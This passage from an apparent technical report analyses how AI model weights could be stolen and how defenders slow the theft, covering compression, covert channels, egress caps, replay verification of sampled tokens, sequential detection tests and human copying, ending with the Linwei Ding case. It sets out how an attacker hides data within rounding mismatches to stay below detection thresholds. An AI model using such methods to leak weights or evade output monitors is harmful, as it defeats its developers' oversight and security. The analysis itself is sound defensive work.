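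The most alarming figure, 160-fold compression, is an extrapolation. At 0.1 bits per weight, Llama-3-70B's compressed weights still appeared close to the originals, which Brown and colleagues took as evidence that larger models may be easier to compress. But they measured only the squared error in the weights and did not check whether the model still worked.

Information theory gives a reason to doubt the extrapolation. If the weights behaved like independent draws from a normal distribution, even the best possible code at 0.1 bits per weight would leave at least 87 percent of their variance unexplained. A nearly faithful copy at that rate would require a great deal of hidden structure in the weights. The larger model's weights may also be smaller in magnitude, which would lower the squared error without improving the compression.

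Even the tested compression levels reduce the safety margin considerably. At 1.15 bits per weight, the one-terabyte checkpoint shrinks to 72 gigabytes, which the GH200 channel between partitions would leak in just over two years instead of 30. In MIRI's example, leaking a 70-billion-parameter model at 5 kilobits per second would take about six months instead of more than three years.

Brown and colleagues combine compression with other factors in a formula for the number of days a theft would take:

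T = M × c / (E × N × s)

M is the model's size in bits, E is the number of bits each user receives per day, N is the number of accounts the attacker controls, and s is the share of each answer in which the attacker can hide data. The paper calls c the "compression ratio", but it must be the fraction of the file that remains after compression. For 32-fold compression, c is 1/32, the value Brown and colleagues use in their estimates. Using 32 instead would make compression lengthen the theft and give a time 1,024 times too long.

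At the top of the ranges for text, the attacker controls 200,000 accounts, each account receives 240,000 bits a day, and a tenth of those bits are hidden data. The channel therefore carries 4.8 billion hidden bits a day, or about 56 kilobits per second. A model of 1.8 trillion weights at two bytes each would take 6,000 days to leak uncompressed and 188 days with 32-fold compression.

The attacker's chance of success is (1 − p)^T, where p is the chance per day that the defender detects the theft and T is the number of days the theft takes. With p at 0.1 percent, compression raises the chance of success from 0.25 percent to 83 percent. These figures depend heavily on p, which is a guess. With p at 1 percent, the attacker succeeds only 15 percent of the time even with compression. The formula also leaves out that a busier attacker may be easier to detect, and that the defender might notice the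 computing work needed to compress the weights on the company's servers.

Attempts to make weights harder to compress have had little success so far. Brown and colleagues trained a model to have less regular weights, but this made them only 3 to 10 percent harder to compress. They had more success with watermarks, faint patterns in the weights that record where and when a copy was made. The watermark survived further training, but they did not test it against deliberate removal. It could help an owner trace a stolen model, but it would not slow the leak.

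### Several channels at once

Combining many slow channels in parallel works especially well for leaking a checkpoint, because a company that serves millions of users keeps many identical copies of it, and each compromised machine can send a different part.

MIRI notes that commercial filters on power cables often still let through frequencies of up to about 10 kilohertz. If the signal is as strong as the noise, one such cable can carry 10,000 bits per second, far too slow to leak an uncompressed one-terabyte checkpoint within two years. But the 64 cables in a unit of eight racks could together carry 640,000 bits per second and leak the checkpoint in 145 days. The survey therefore proposes adding artificial noise to each cable, which should reduce the capacity to tens of bits per second.

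The same problem arises if a site applies a limit to each group of racks. If a data centre has 100 groups and each leaks 5 kilobits per second, the total is 500 kilobits per second, enough to move the terabyte in about six months or the 72-gigabyte compressed version in 13 days. To keep the compressed version from leaking within two years, the site would have to hold each group to 91 bits per second. That is slightly below the rate the Orange Book called "high" in 1985, so a checkpoint's size does not always justify a looser limit on each channel.

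An egress limit at a single exit avoids this addition, because all the data leaving through that exit has to fit under one cap, however many machines the attacker controls. The limit does not cover radio, vibration or an unrecorded second cable, so a site still needs a separate estimate of the total for those routes.

### Compressing the permitted traffic

A bandwidth cap can't be lower than the rate at which the model legitimately has to send data. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a GPU running DeepSeek-R1 produces at most around 10,000 tokens per second. At two bytes per token, a group of 72 GPUs sends up to about 1.4 megabytes per second. If an attacker replaced all of that traffic with weights, the 1.34-terabyte model would leak in 11 days. With 100 such groups behind one exit, it would take less than three hours.

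Rinberg reaches a similar conclusion for a whole company, based on a rough guess that OpenAI sends about a terabyte of text per day. If uploads were capped at that level, a one-terabyte model could leak in a day. Redwood Research had suggested that a model might generate no more tokens in total than it has parameters, which would make a lifetime limit on uploads possible. If Rinberg's guess is roughly right, a popular model could generate more tokens than it has parameters within days.

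Greenblatt's remedy was to compress the outputs so that the cap could be lower. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) tested several ways to do this in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*. In the simplest, the sender and receiver run the same small language model to predict the next token. The sender uses very few bits for a token to which the model assigned a high probability and more for an unlikely one, and the receiver can reconstruct the text exactly.

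The table shows how long the cap would delay the theft of a one-terabyte model, according to Rinberg's post, if the service normally sends a terabyte per day.

| Method | Compressed size as a share of the original | Days to steal the model |
|---|---:|---:|
| No compression | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction by a general small model | 0.18 | 5 |
| Prediction by small models adapted to each topic | 0.09 | 10 |
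| Asking the large model for a shorter answer, then compressing it | 0.03 to 0.04 | 20 |
| Sending only ten yes-or-no answers | 0.0006 to 0.004 | 250 |

The estimates for exact compression are probably about double what they should be. Rinberg's terabyte figure is based on two bytes per token, but plain English text takes about four, and the compression figures appear to use plain text as their baseline. At four bytes per token, the topic models would extend the time to five or six days instead of ten.

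The last method resembles the game Twenty Questions. A small model outside the boundary answers the user's question, then generates ten yes-or-no questions about its answer for the large model to answer. The large model can run a copy of the small one to reproduce the questions, so only ten bits have to cross the boundary outward. Rinberg and colleagues used Anthropic's Haiku as the small model and Opus as the large one. On problems that Opus could solve and Haiku could not, the method corrected 23 to 72 percent of Haiku's answers on easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones.

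Haiku achieved much of this improvement without Opus. On a set of school mathematics problems, Haiku corrected 19 percent of its mistakes when it answered its own questions and 23 percent when Opus answered them. On a harder mathematics competition, Haiku did slightly better alone. A service that relied on this method would give many users wrong answers that the large model could have avoided, so the 250 days are not yet achievable. Exact compression avoids this problem, but it requires both sides to do computation for every token.

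Compression helps only if the operator then lowers the cap, because it does not make the attacker's own data smaller or harder to send. The operator also has to leave room for busy periods, and an attacker can use that spare capacity without displacing anyone's answers. According to another comment below Rinberg's post, taking all the capacity for a day would be conspicuous because every customer's request would fail. An attacker who sent only 1 percent of a terabyte per day would need 100 days to send the full terabyte.

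By these numbers, a large public service would far exceed a cap of 127 kilobits per second. At two bytes per token, the cap allows about 7,900 tokens per second, less than the estimated maximum output of one GPU. Compression with topic models might raise the limit to about 44,000 tokens per second, or the output of four or five GPUs. An enclave used mainly for internal research is more likely to stay under the cap because it can keep most of its text inside. The SL5 Standard suggests removing the model's intermediate reasoning and sending out only the results that people or other systems need.

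## Leakage through the answers a model is allowed to send

A company that sells access to a model has to send customers answers computed from the weights. Under the Bell-LaPadula rules, every answer would carry the weights' label and no customer could read it. The company therefore has to exempt the server from this restriction, as Bell exempted trusted programs. Noninterference cannot hold either, because the answers are supposed to depend on the weights.

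The exemption is safe only while the server behaves as intended. An attacker who controlled the server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers to an accomplice with a customer account. An egress limit cannot stop this form of steganography, because it has to let legitimate answers through. However, the operator can check whether the server sent the answers it should have.

### Replaying an answer with the same seed

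A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a sampler then picks one partly at random, so many different answers to the same prompt look plausible. A compromised server could hide data in its choice of tokens. But the sampler's random numbers are computed from a starting number called the seed, so anyone who has the weights, the prompt, the settings and the seed can work out which token the sampler should have picked.

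Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, describe the method that most current software uses, known as Gumbel-Max sampling. The sampler adds a random offset to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total:

total for token i = score of i + T × offset of i

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Once the seed fixes the offsets, only one token is correct.

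Replay verification, which researchers proposed as a defence against weight theft in November 2025, takes four steps:

1. A trusted logger records each prompt, answer, seed and model version.
2. A separate verification server selects some of the answers at random.
3. The verifier runs a trusted copy of the model over the prompt and the finished answer in a single pass, which gives the scores at every position.
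4. It recomputes the correct token at each position and compares it with the one the server sent.

The verifier calculates each position's scores from the tokens that the server actually sent, so one mismatch does not affect the comparison at later positions. Checking also takes less computing time than generation. Karvonen and colleagues note that a model often processes finished text three to five times as fast as it generates new text.

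### Why an honest server sometimes fails the check

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of a sum can change its result. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. A GPU adds long lists of numbers in an order that can depend on how many requests it is handling at once. The resulting differences are tiny and change the chosen token only when the top two candidates are nearly tied. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98 percent of tokens matched on replay, and that when a token didn't match, there were usually only two or three candidates.

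The verifier has to tolerate these honest mismatches, and an attacker can hide data among them. If the verifier would accept only one token at a position, the server has no choice there and can hide nothing. If it would accept two, the server can hide at most one bit. For a whole answer,

hidden bits ≤ log2 n1 + log2 n2 + log2 n3 + ...

where n1 is the number of tokens the verifier would accept at the first position, n2 the number at the second, and so on. This limit holds for any code the attacker might use.

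Replay verification sorts tokens into three classes. A token is "safe" if ordinary rounding could explain it. A token that rounding cannot plausibly explain is "suspicious" if it is still among the model's highest-scoring candidates, and "dangerous" if it is not. Honest servers occasionally produce suspicious and dangerous tokens, so the leakage calculation must also count data hidden in them. With a cutoff at the top eight candidates, a suspicious token can carry up to three bits.

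### A slowdown of 200 times

The developers tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they limited hidden data to less than 0.5 percent of what a server could send if it chose every token freely. A free choice among 150,000 tokens carries about 17 bits, so the limit is roughly 0.09 bits per token.

The reported false-positive rate is below 0.01 percent, but it counts only honest tokens classed as dangerous. The plotted settings allowed up to another 0.5 percent of tokens to be classed as suspicious. An operator who investigated every suspicious token would therefore have far more work than the false-positive rate suggests.

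Limiting hidden data to 0.5 percent of a service's output slows a theft by a factor of 200. If the service sends a terabyte of text per day, as in the previous section, an attacker who controlled every token and received every answer would get 5 gigabytes of hidden data per day. Taking a one-terabyte checkpoint would then require 200 days instead of one. That rate, about 463 kilobits per second, is more than three times the rate that would leak the checkpoint in two years. A copy compressed to 72 gigabytes would take about two weeks.

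The factor of 200 overstates the benefit of replay verification in one respect, because it compares replay verification with no checking at all. A server that chose every token freely would send gibberish, which a much simpler filter would catch. Replay verification would slow an attacker who already had to write plausible text by a smaller factor.

In other respects the calculation favours the attacker. Most answers go to honest customers, and an accomplice who received 1 percent of them would need almost four years to receive even the compressed copy. The attacker may also be unable to learn the seed in advance, in which case the developers estimate a leak of about 0.02 bits per token if the attacker has little time to search for useful answers. This estimate assumes that 2 percent of positions have two acceptable tokens, and nobody knows how far an attacker could raise that share by choosing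 unusual prompts.

### What the verifier has to trust

The limit depends on several conditions that a thorough break-in could violate:

- The verification server must run honest code, and its own outgoing connection must be too slow to serve as an exit for the weights.
- The log must include every answer, and nobody may be able to alter it afterwards.
- The attacker must not be able to predict which answers the verifier will select.
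- The attacker must not be able to choose the seeds. Otherwise the choice of seed could itself carry data, and the replay would match perfectly.
- No data may leave by another route, such as the timing of the tokens.

Separate equipment could help with the last condition. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway that retimes network packets and rewrites the parts of their headers that a sender could otherwise choose freely. The gateway was designed for inspectors checking compliance with an AI treaty, but a company could use the same technique to protect its weights.

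Checking a random sample of records keeps the workload small. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of including at least one false record. But the verifier must also recognise an altered answer when it checks one, and it may not if the attacker has kept every token within the range of honest rounding errors.

### Pooling evidence across answers

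To catch a patient attacker, the verifier has to combine weak evidence from many answers without repeatedly accusing an honest server. The 2025 proposal left this step to the operator. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, began by testing a rule that raises an alarm at the first dangerous token. This rule falsely flagged 98 to 100 percent of honest streams within 250 answers.

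The number of tokens explains most of this. In their tests, 250 answers contained roughly 52,000 to 112,000 tokens, so even a false-positive rate of 0.01 percent per token would produce 5 to 11 false alarms. The rule also never caught the weaker of their two attackers, whose tokens were always among the model's top candidates, which the rule does not count as dangerous.

Their own test examines whole answers. It asks whether an answer contains a mismatch at a position where the gap between the two highest totals was at least a certain size. Rounding is a poor explanation for a mismatch across a wide gap. The test uses seven gap sizes, starting at zero, and keeps a score for each. Every score starts at 1, and after each answer the test multiplies it by

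1 + λ(A − q)

A is 1 if the answer contained such a mismatch and 0 otherwise. q is a cautious upper estimate of how often honest answers contain one, based on 125 answers from a period when the server was known to be honest. The test sets λ using only earlier answers and keeps it at zero unless such mismatches have been more frequent than q.

For an honest server, the average multiplier is therefore at most 1, so the scores don't tend to grow. The test raises an alarm when the average of the seven scores reaches 200. By Ville's inequality, an honest server has at most a 0.5 percent chance of ever reaching that threshold. Another 0.5 percent covers the possibility that q is too low, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1 percent, however long the monitoring continues.

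If none of the 125 honest answers contained a mismatch at one of the wider gaps, the test would set q at about 5.6 percent for that gap. If the first four monitored answers then all contained a mismatch there, the score for that gap would rise to about 7,300, enough by itself to bring the average of the seven scores above 200.

The weaker attacker in the experiments could not see the seed, so some of its mismatches fell at wide gaps. The stronger attacker knew the seed and changed tokens only at near-ties. It hid about 0.01 bits per token at its lowest rate, 0.02 at its middle rate and 0.03 to 0.05 at its highest. The last three columns show how often the test detected it within 250 answers.

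| Model | Weaker attacker: median answers before alarm | Stronger, lowest rate | Stronger, middle rate | Stronger, highest rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0% | 45.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 5.6% | 100% | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0% | 0% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The test detected the weaker attacker in every stream and never raised an alarm on an honest stream. But each result comes from 1,000 reshufflings of the same 250 answers, so it gives little evidence of how much detection times would vary in a new deployment.

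The last two models in the table are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of their parts, called experts. Their honest answers had three to four times the mismatch rate of the other two models, including at wide gaps, which made the stronger attacker harder to detect. A tiny rounding difference may grow by sending a token to a different expert, but Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that four models are too few to establish this.

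The 1 percent guarantee also assumes that prompts, hardware and software stay as they were during calibration. A routine software update or unusual prompts from an attacker may break that assumption.

### Fast, intermediate and slow leaks

How much replay verification helps depends on how fast the attacker tries to leak data. In a fast leak, the server replaces whole answers with weight data. This could move a terabyte in days, but the verifier would detect the leak the first time it checked an altered answer.

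At intermediate rates, no single answer is enough to prove a leak, but evidence pooled across answers soon is. The weaker attacker hid 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token. Given the average length of the answers, it could have sent about 130 to 740 bits before the median alarm. That is a negligible part of a checkpoint, but on three of the four models it is more than the size of a 256-bit encryption key.

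A slow leak stays within the honest error rate. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the stronger attacker working at its highest rate would leak about 2,100 bits, or eight such keys, in 250 answers without triggering an alarm. Leaking a one-terabyte checkpoint would take about 260 trillion tokens. At two bytes per token, a service sending a terabyte of text per day would need about 17 months to send that many, even if the accomplice received every answer. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues likewise conclude that such rates may slow bulk theft enough but do not stop small secrets from leaking.

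Longer monitoring might not catch a slow leak. With q at 5.6 percent, an attacker who caused that kind of mismatch in 5 percent of answers could continue indefinitely. More calibration would help, since 12,500 honest answers without such a mismatch would lower q to about 0.06 percent.

### Making the replay exact

If an honest server always produced the same bits, the verifier would not have to tolerate any mismatches, but the deterministic software this requires has been slow. *LLM-42* (2026) reported in January that operators largely confined such software to debugging and verification. In one of its examples, a single request that needed deterministic output cut the throughput of the whole batch by 56 percent.

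By November, *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) had made each answer independent of the other requests in its batch while taking only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software. The existing deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. The models it used included Qwen3-30B-A3B, on which the stronger attacker had escaped detection completely.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) leaves the standard software unchanged and records what the verifier needs to reproduce its rounding. Most of this information, such as the hardware and software versions, stays fixed while the server runs, so the main addition is the batch size at each step. The method fails for a few routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order. A compromised server might also choose its batch sizes to influence how near-ties are resolved, which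 *Detent*'s approach prevents.

Exact replay still needs accurate logs, trusted seeds and a secure verifier, and it protects only the answers that the verifier checks. If it checks one answer in 10,000, a compromised server can send about 10,000 altered answers, on average, before the verifier selects one. At 500 tokens per answer and two bytes per token, those answers could carry 10 megabytes. That is only 0.001 percent of a one-terabyte checkpoint, but it is enough for more than 300,000 encryption keys. To protect keys this way, an operator would have to check every answer before releasing it, which would add delay and computing costs. Keeping the keys off the servers that generate the answers would probably be easier.

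## What people can carry out by reading, typing and photographing

Replay checks and egress limits control what machines send, but employees can also carry information out in their heads, on their phones and on drives. Someone with no equipment is far too slow to leak a checkpoint, but a camera or a drive can remove that limit. Some valuable secrets are also short enough to say aloud.

### How a secret loses its label

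Suppose a cleared engineer opens a secret file at work. The TCB compares the labels, finds that the engineer may read the file, and displays it. That evening the engineer types the main points into a laptop at home. The new file has no label, although its contents came from a secret file.

No program broke either Bell-LaPadula rule when the user read the file at work and typed its contents at home. A high program at work read a high file and wrote to a high screen, and an ordinary program at home read a keyboard. Enforcing labels on the home machine would not have helped, because a computer cannot determine where typed words came from. Gligor describes the same problem in a system that protects data from tampering. The system trusts each user to work at a certain level and labels whatever the user types with the level of the current login.

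The label rules are meant to confine programs, not to stop people from carrying out information by reading, typing or photographing it. Organisations rely on clearances, which involve background checks, to keep out employees who would leak on purpose.

Gligor's guide applies the same reasoning to administrators. It leaves out channels that only administrators or operators could exploit through privileged software and calls their use "an irrelevant threat". The organisation has to trust these people anyway, and they usually have more effective ways to disclose secrets, such as copying a whole disk, so slowing a disk quota channel would achieve little against them.

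That argument depends on the easier ways staying available. If a company bans drives, blocks uploads and requires two people for every administrative action, a slow channel may become an administrator's best remaining option. A company that tightens its other controls should therefore reconsider the exclusion.

### How fast people speak, type and memorise

Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, measured how much information speech carries per second in 17 languages. According to CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* (2019), ten native speakers of each language read 15 short texts aloud, and the researchers multiplied syllables per second by the average information in a syllable. That average ranged from 5 to 8 bits across languages, but speakers of languages with less information per syllable spoke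 faster, so the result was always close to 39 bits per second.

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) reviewed measurements of many other activities and concluded that human behaviour in general carries about 10 bits per second. Typing is their main example. An advanced typist produces 120 words per minute, or about 10 characters per second. English is predictable enough that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist transmits about 10 bits per second.

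The table gives some of their figures and the time each rate would need for a one-terabyte checkpoint, with no breaks or mistakes.

| Activity | Bits per second | Time for 1 TB |
|---|---:|---:|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes (record) | 4.9 | 52,000 years |
| Typing English | 10 | 25,000 years |
| Following a spoken presentation in English | 13 | 20,000 years |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards (record) | 17.7 | 14,000 years |
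| Speaking | 39 | 6,500 years |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 | 5,600 to 9,100 years |

Speaking probably appears to be three times as fast as listening because the two calculations count information differently. Coupé and colleagues measured how predictable a syllable was from the one before it. The estimate of 1 bit per character also accounts for longer stretches of preceding text, which make the next letter easier to guess.

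Model weights have little of this predictability, and Zheng and Meister note that typists slow sharply on random characters. The memory records are therefore a better guide to how people handle weights, though they come from champions working for a few minutes at most. Even at a sustained 15 bits per second, which is a generous assumption, a terabyte would take about 17,000 years. Compressing the checkpoint to 72 gigabytes would reduce this to about 1,200 years.

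If people shared the work, leaking the full terabyte in two years would take about 8,500 of them typing day and night, and leaking the compressed version would take about 600.

An exceptional memory would make little difference. Zheng and Meister found one report, from 1970, of a person who seemed to memorise a pattern of 10,000 random dots at around 100 bits per second. They doubt the report, partly because no later study has supported it. Even at that rate, memorising a terabyte would take 2,500 years.

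These figures measure only deliberate actions that affect the result of a task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) gives the example of a typist who presses the same key slightly harder. The text stays the same, so the extra force does not count as information. This measure suits leaks through typing or speech, because the recipient needs the text or the words.

People can reproduce ordinary documents faster than 10 bits per second, however. Typing a page of 3,000 characters takes five minutes. The stored page occupies 24,000 bits, so the typist reproduces the file at 80 bits per second.

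### When a device does the copying

A person who photographs a screen also works slowly, but each photograph captures the whole screen. Suppose a screen displays raw data as 50 lines of 80 hexadecimal digits, which carry 4 bits each. One photograph captures 16,000 bits. At one photograph every two seconds, the rate is 8,000 bits per second, more than 500 times the rate assumed for typing.

The table extends this estimate to other devices. It assumes a video that captures 30 different screens per second, a terminal connection that delivers a million hexadecimal digits per second, and a drive that stores 100 megabytes per second. The figures are illustrative, not measured, and don't account for reading errors.

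| Method | Bits per second | 1 TB checkpoint | Compressed to 72 GB |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Typing or dictating | 15 | 17,000 years | 1,200 years |
| Photographing a screen every two seconds | 8,000 | 32 years | 2.3 years |
| Filming a changing screen | 480,000 | 193 days | 14 days |
| Recording terminal output | 4,000,000 | 23 days | 40 hours |
| Copying to a removable drive | 800,000,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 minutes |

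An engineer who prints a large file to a terminal window sees only a blur, but the program that draws the window receives every character and may keep the text so that the engineer can scroll back. If that program runs on a laptop outside the protected network, printing the file sends all of it out of the network. The Orange Book based its threshold of 100 bits per second on the speed of slow teletypes, a limit that modern terminals don't have.

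Typing speed doesn't limit how much a person can copy and paste, because selecting a document takes the same few keystrokes whether it has one page or a thousand.

An outsider can also take the photographs. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report on protecting AI research secrets (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), lists ways to watch or listen from outside. In one case from 1980, US drug agents used a telescope to read the labels on containers in an apartment across the street. Researchers have also reconstructed what a phone was displaying by intercepting the radio signal its screen cable gave off. Outsiders can see only what appears on the screen, so they are more likely to obtain a diagram or a page of code than a checkpoint.

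### Controls that keep people slow

A company that wants to rely on human slowness has to close the faster routes. The RAND report sets out five security levels for research secrets, each designed for a more capable attacker. Level 3 is for insiders and organised criminals, level 4 for the standard operations of leading state groups, and level 5 for the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. These are some of the measures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add at each level:

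| Fast route | Measure | Level |
|---|---|---:|
| Removable drives | Ban on external removable media | 3 |
| Copy and paste, screenshots | Clipboard and screen-capture controls | 3 |
| Employees' own computers | Ban on using personal devices for AI research | 3 |
| Phones and cameras near screens | Ban on external devices in secure research areas | 4 |
| Items carried out of the building | Screening at the exit | 4 |
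| Screens at home | Remote work only from approved locations | 4 |
| Screens at home | No remote work on the protected research | 5 |

Screen-capture controls stop software from saving an image of the screen, but they don't stop someone from photographing the monitor with a phone. The ban on external devices appears only at level 4, so a company that stops at level 3 should check whether its other rules keep phones away from sensitive screens.

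Terminals need a limit on how fast they display text. By Zheng and Meister's figures, people read 28 to 45 characters per second, so a full screen of 4,000 characters takes about 90 to 140 seconds to read. A limit of one new screen every ten seconds would still let people skim easily. At one byte per character, it would allow at most 3,200 bits per second, and displaying a terabyte at that rate would take 79 years.

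As with groups of racks, the company has to add up the output rates of its terminals. If an attacker recorded the output of 100 engineers' terminals around the clock, the total would be 320,000 bits per second. At that rate, the full checkpoint would leak in about nine and a half months and the compressed version in three weeks.

These controls make work harder. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect level 3 to impose noticeable constraints, and levels 4 and 5 to change how an organisation operates. Some of the experts they consulted who had a background in traditional cybersecurity doubted that the more advanced physical measures were necessary or worth the cost, but most of those from the intelligence community considered them essential for defending against states.

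### The key to a copy that has already left

Anyone with a copy of a large encrypted file needs only a short key to read it. The SL5 Standard, for example, lets data that is too large for the egress limit leave on encrypted drives. A thief who copies one of these drives then has only the decryption key left to steal. A 256-bit key is 64 hexadecimal digits long, fits on a sticky note and takes less than a minute to read aloud. In five minutes, the record holder for binary digits memorised enough for more than five such keys.

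Replacing keys often, as in Gligor's example of eight-hour keys, does not protect an encrypted checkpoint once a copy has been stolen, because the old key still decrypts that copy. The key must stay secret for as long as the weights matter, possibly several years, so even a channel of 0.1 bits per second is far too fast.

People often handle short secrets carelessly. According to an earlier RAND report cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, 57 percent of employees write passwords on sticky notes, and about 5.5 in every 1,000 code changes on GitHub contain an unprotected password, key or similar secret. These figures do not measure how companies treat the keys to their checkpoints, but they suggest that a rule against writing keys down is not enough.

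It is safer if nobody sees the key. A hardware device can hold it and decrypt the file internally, so an employee can request decryption but has nothing to memorise. The employee would still need a fast route to take out the decrypted checkpoint, which is a terabyte. A company can also divide a key into shares, so that one person can leak only one share. The RAND report lists this kind of cryptography at level 3. At level 4, it lists a requirement that two people approve access to the most sensitive secrets.

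### Small fine-tuning adapters

Fine-tuning adjusts a finished model for a particular task. Instead of storing a new value for every weight, developers can store an adapter, a much smaller set of numbers that modifies the original weights. In a common design, low-rank adaptation, the change to a table of weights with m rows and n columns is the product of two thin tables. One has m rows and r columns, and the other has r rows and n columns. The adapter therefore stores

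r × (m + n) numbers instead of m × n

The developer chooses r, the rank. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, an adapter of rank 8 stores 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

The next table applies this formula to two hypothetical models. It assumes that the adapter changes two square matrices in each layer and stores each number in two bytes.

| Table width | Layers | Rank | Adapter size | At 15 bits per second | By photograph, at 8,000 |
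|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4,096 | 32 | 1 | 1 MB | 6.5 days | 17 minutes |
| 4,096 | 32 | 8 | 8.4 MB | 52 days | 2.3 hours |
| 4,096 | 32 | 64 | 67 MB | 1.1 years | 19 hours |
| 16,384 | 128 | 8 | 134 MB | 2.3 years | 37 hours |

Typing out even the smallest adapter would take about 20 days at eight hours a day, and a few mistakes in the wrong place could ruin the copy. An adapter's size therefore still gives it some protection against typing, but very little against a camera and none against someone copying it to a drive.

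An adapter works only with the model it modifies, so it is of little use to a thief who does not have that model. But many companies build products by fine-tuning open-weight models, which anyone can download. Such a company's adapter may contain everything it added to the model, and a limit based on the size of the full model would leave the adapter almost unprotected.

### Research know-how

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insights" for techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Examples include a new model architecture, a way of cleaning training data, and a method that makes a finished model run faster. Some can be explained in a few sentences. Participants in the RAND workshop said that even the attention mechanism, the central idea behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a conversation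 at a party.

Half an hour of speech at 160 words per minute contains 4,800 words, or about eight pages. That is plenty to explain what a team tried, what worked and what failed.

Other know-how, such as a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code, is much larger but still tiny compared with a checkpoint. At an average of 40 characters per line, 50,000 lines contain 2 million characters. A fast typist could in principle copy them in 56 hours, and someone photographing 50 lines every two seconds would need about 33 minutes. Someone who understood the system might need to remember only the design and could write new code later.

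Know-how can also be very valuable. According to the RAND report, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that pace, an idea equivalent to a year of progress would let a thief train a model of the same quality with about a third of the computing power. Unlike a stolen checkpoint, which is only one model, the idea could also help the thief train later models.

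A thief needs computers, data and skilled engineers to use stolen know-how, whereas a stolen checkpoint is useful to anyone who can run it. Know-how also loses its value, sometimes within weeks, if another team makes the same discovery.

People may leak know-how unintentionally. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe elicitation, in which a spy steers a friendly conversation towards a secret. AI researchers are used to discussing their work at conferences and may not realise which details their employer wants to protect. Former employees are another risk because they take their knowledge with them. No label or egress limit applies to either route. An employer can limit how much each person knows by dividing research into compartments, but this is difficult when researchers need to combine ideas from several projects.

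The workshop participants consistently rated people being recruited, manipulated or careless as the most important category of threat. This evidence is useful but limited, because it reflects the judgement of 20 experts rather than a count of actual thefts, and the report lists only one of the experts as an AI researcher.

### The Linwei Ding case

The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, shows how little data a serious theft may involve. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, Ding began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. Prosecutors said he copied text from Google's files into a notes application on a company laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded those, which allegedly got them past Google's data loss prevention software, meant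 to detect confidential material leaving the network.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* reports that the engineer took more than 2,000 pages. The pages described the chips in Google's AI data centres, the software that coordinates thousands of the chips and the cards that connect them to the network.

If each page had 3,000 characters, the text would total about 6 megabytes, or 0.0006 percent of a one-terabyte checkpoint. At that size, the text was uploaded at an average of about 1.6 bits per second, slightly above the rate that the Orange Book accepted in most settings. An egress limit of 127 kilobits per second, low enough to make stealing a terabyte take two years, would have let all the text through in just over six minutes. Diagrams and formatting probably made the files larger, but not by enough to affect the comparison with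 a checkpoint.

Ding used copy and paste, which is faster than typing. But a person could have leaked the same amount by typing, since 6 million characters would take about 21 eight-hour days. RAND's clipboard controls might have stopped Ding's method, and so might a rule that company laptops can upload only to approved accounts.

The RAND report cites the case as an example of the risk from former employees. Ding made the uploads while still working at Google, so checks on departing staff might have uncovered them but would have come too late to prevent them. Ding downloaded the files to a personal computer less than two weeks before resigning.

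A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The defence had argued that the files were personal notes, and The Wire China reported that prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the alleged secrets to anyone. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the trade secret convictions but threw out the espionage convictions, finding too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). In his ruling, Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

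On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. The sentence also included two years of supervised release and almost $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October, the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing the conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

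In this case, someone whose methods a judge considered feeble took thousands of pages from one of the world's largest technology companies over almost a year. The case does not establish how much the stolen documents would have helped a competitor.

### Should checkpoint size decide what to protect?

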